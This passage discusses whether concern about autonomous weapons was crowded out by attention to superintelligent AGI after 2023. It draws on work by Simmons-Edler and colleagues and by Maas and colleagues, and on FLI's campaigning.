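By 2024 some researchers thought that autonomous weapons had lost attention to other AI risks, rather than the reverse. Simmons-Edler and colleagues complained that autonomous weapons had recently received little attention compared with superintelligent AGI, although the danger from weapons was nearer and required fewer assumptions about future technology. Their examples of concern about other AI risks included publications by FLI and Bengio, both of whom had supported the 2015 letter.

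They did not measure attention, but other evidence fits their complaint. Maas and colleagues found that, with a few exceptions, researchers on global catastrophe had paid relatively little attention to military AI and had concentrated on advanced systems that civilians might build. If the 2015 letter had diverted these researchers, their literature should have contained much more about weapons. FLI's large public letters have also moved towards advanced AI since 2023, though it still campaigns for a weapons treaty.

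This does not establish that AGI took attention that weapons would otherwise have had. ChatGPT drew the attention of many people who had never thought about either subject, and the war in Ukraine gave journalists more reason to write about drones. The International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main meetings, also accepted the paper by Simmons-Edler and colleagues, so its organisers had not lost interest in weapons. But it is hard to reconcile a strong dilution of concern about catastrophic AI risk with the fact that people working on weapons were the ones who felt neglected in the years when AI safety gained the most money and political attention.
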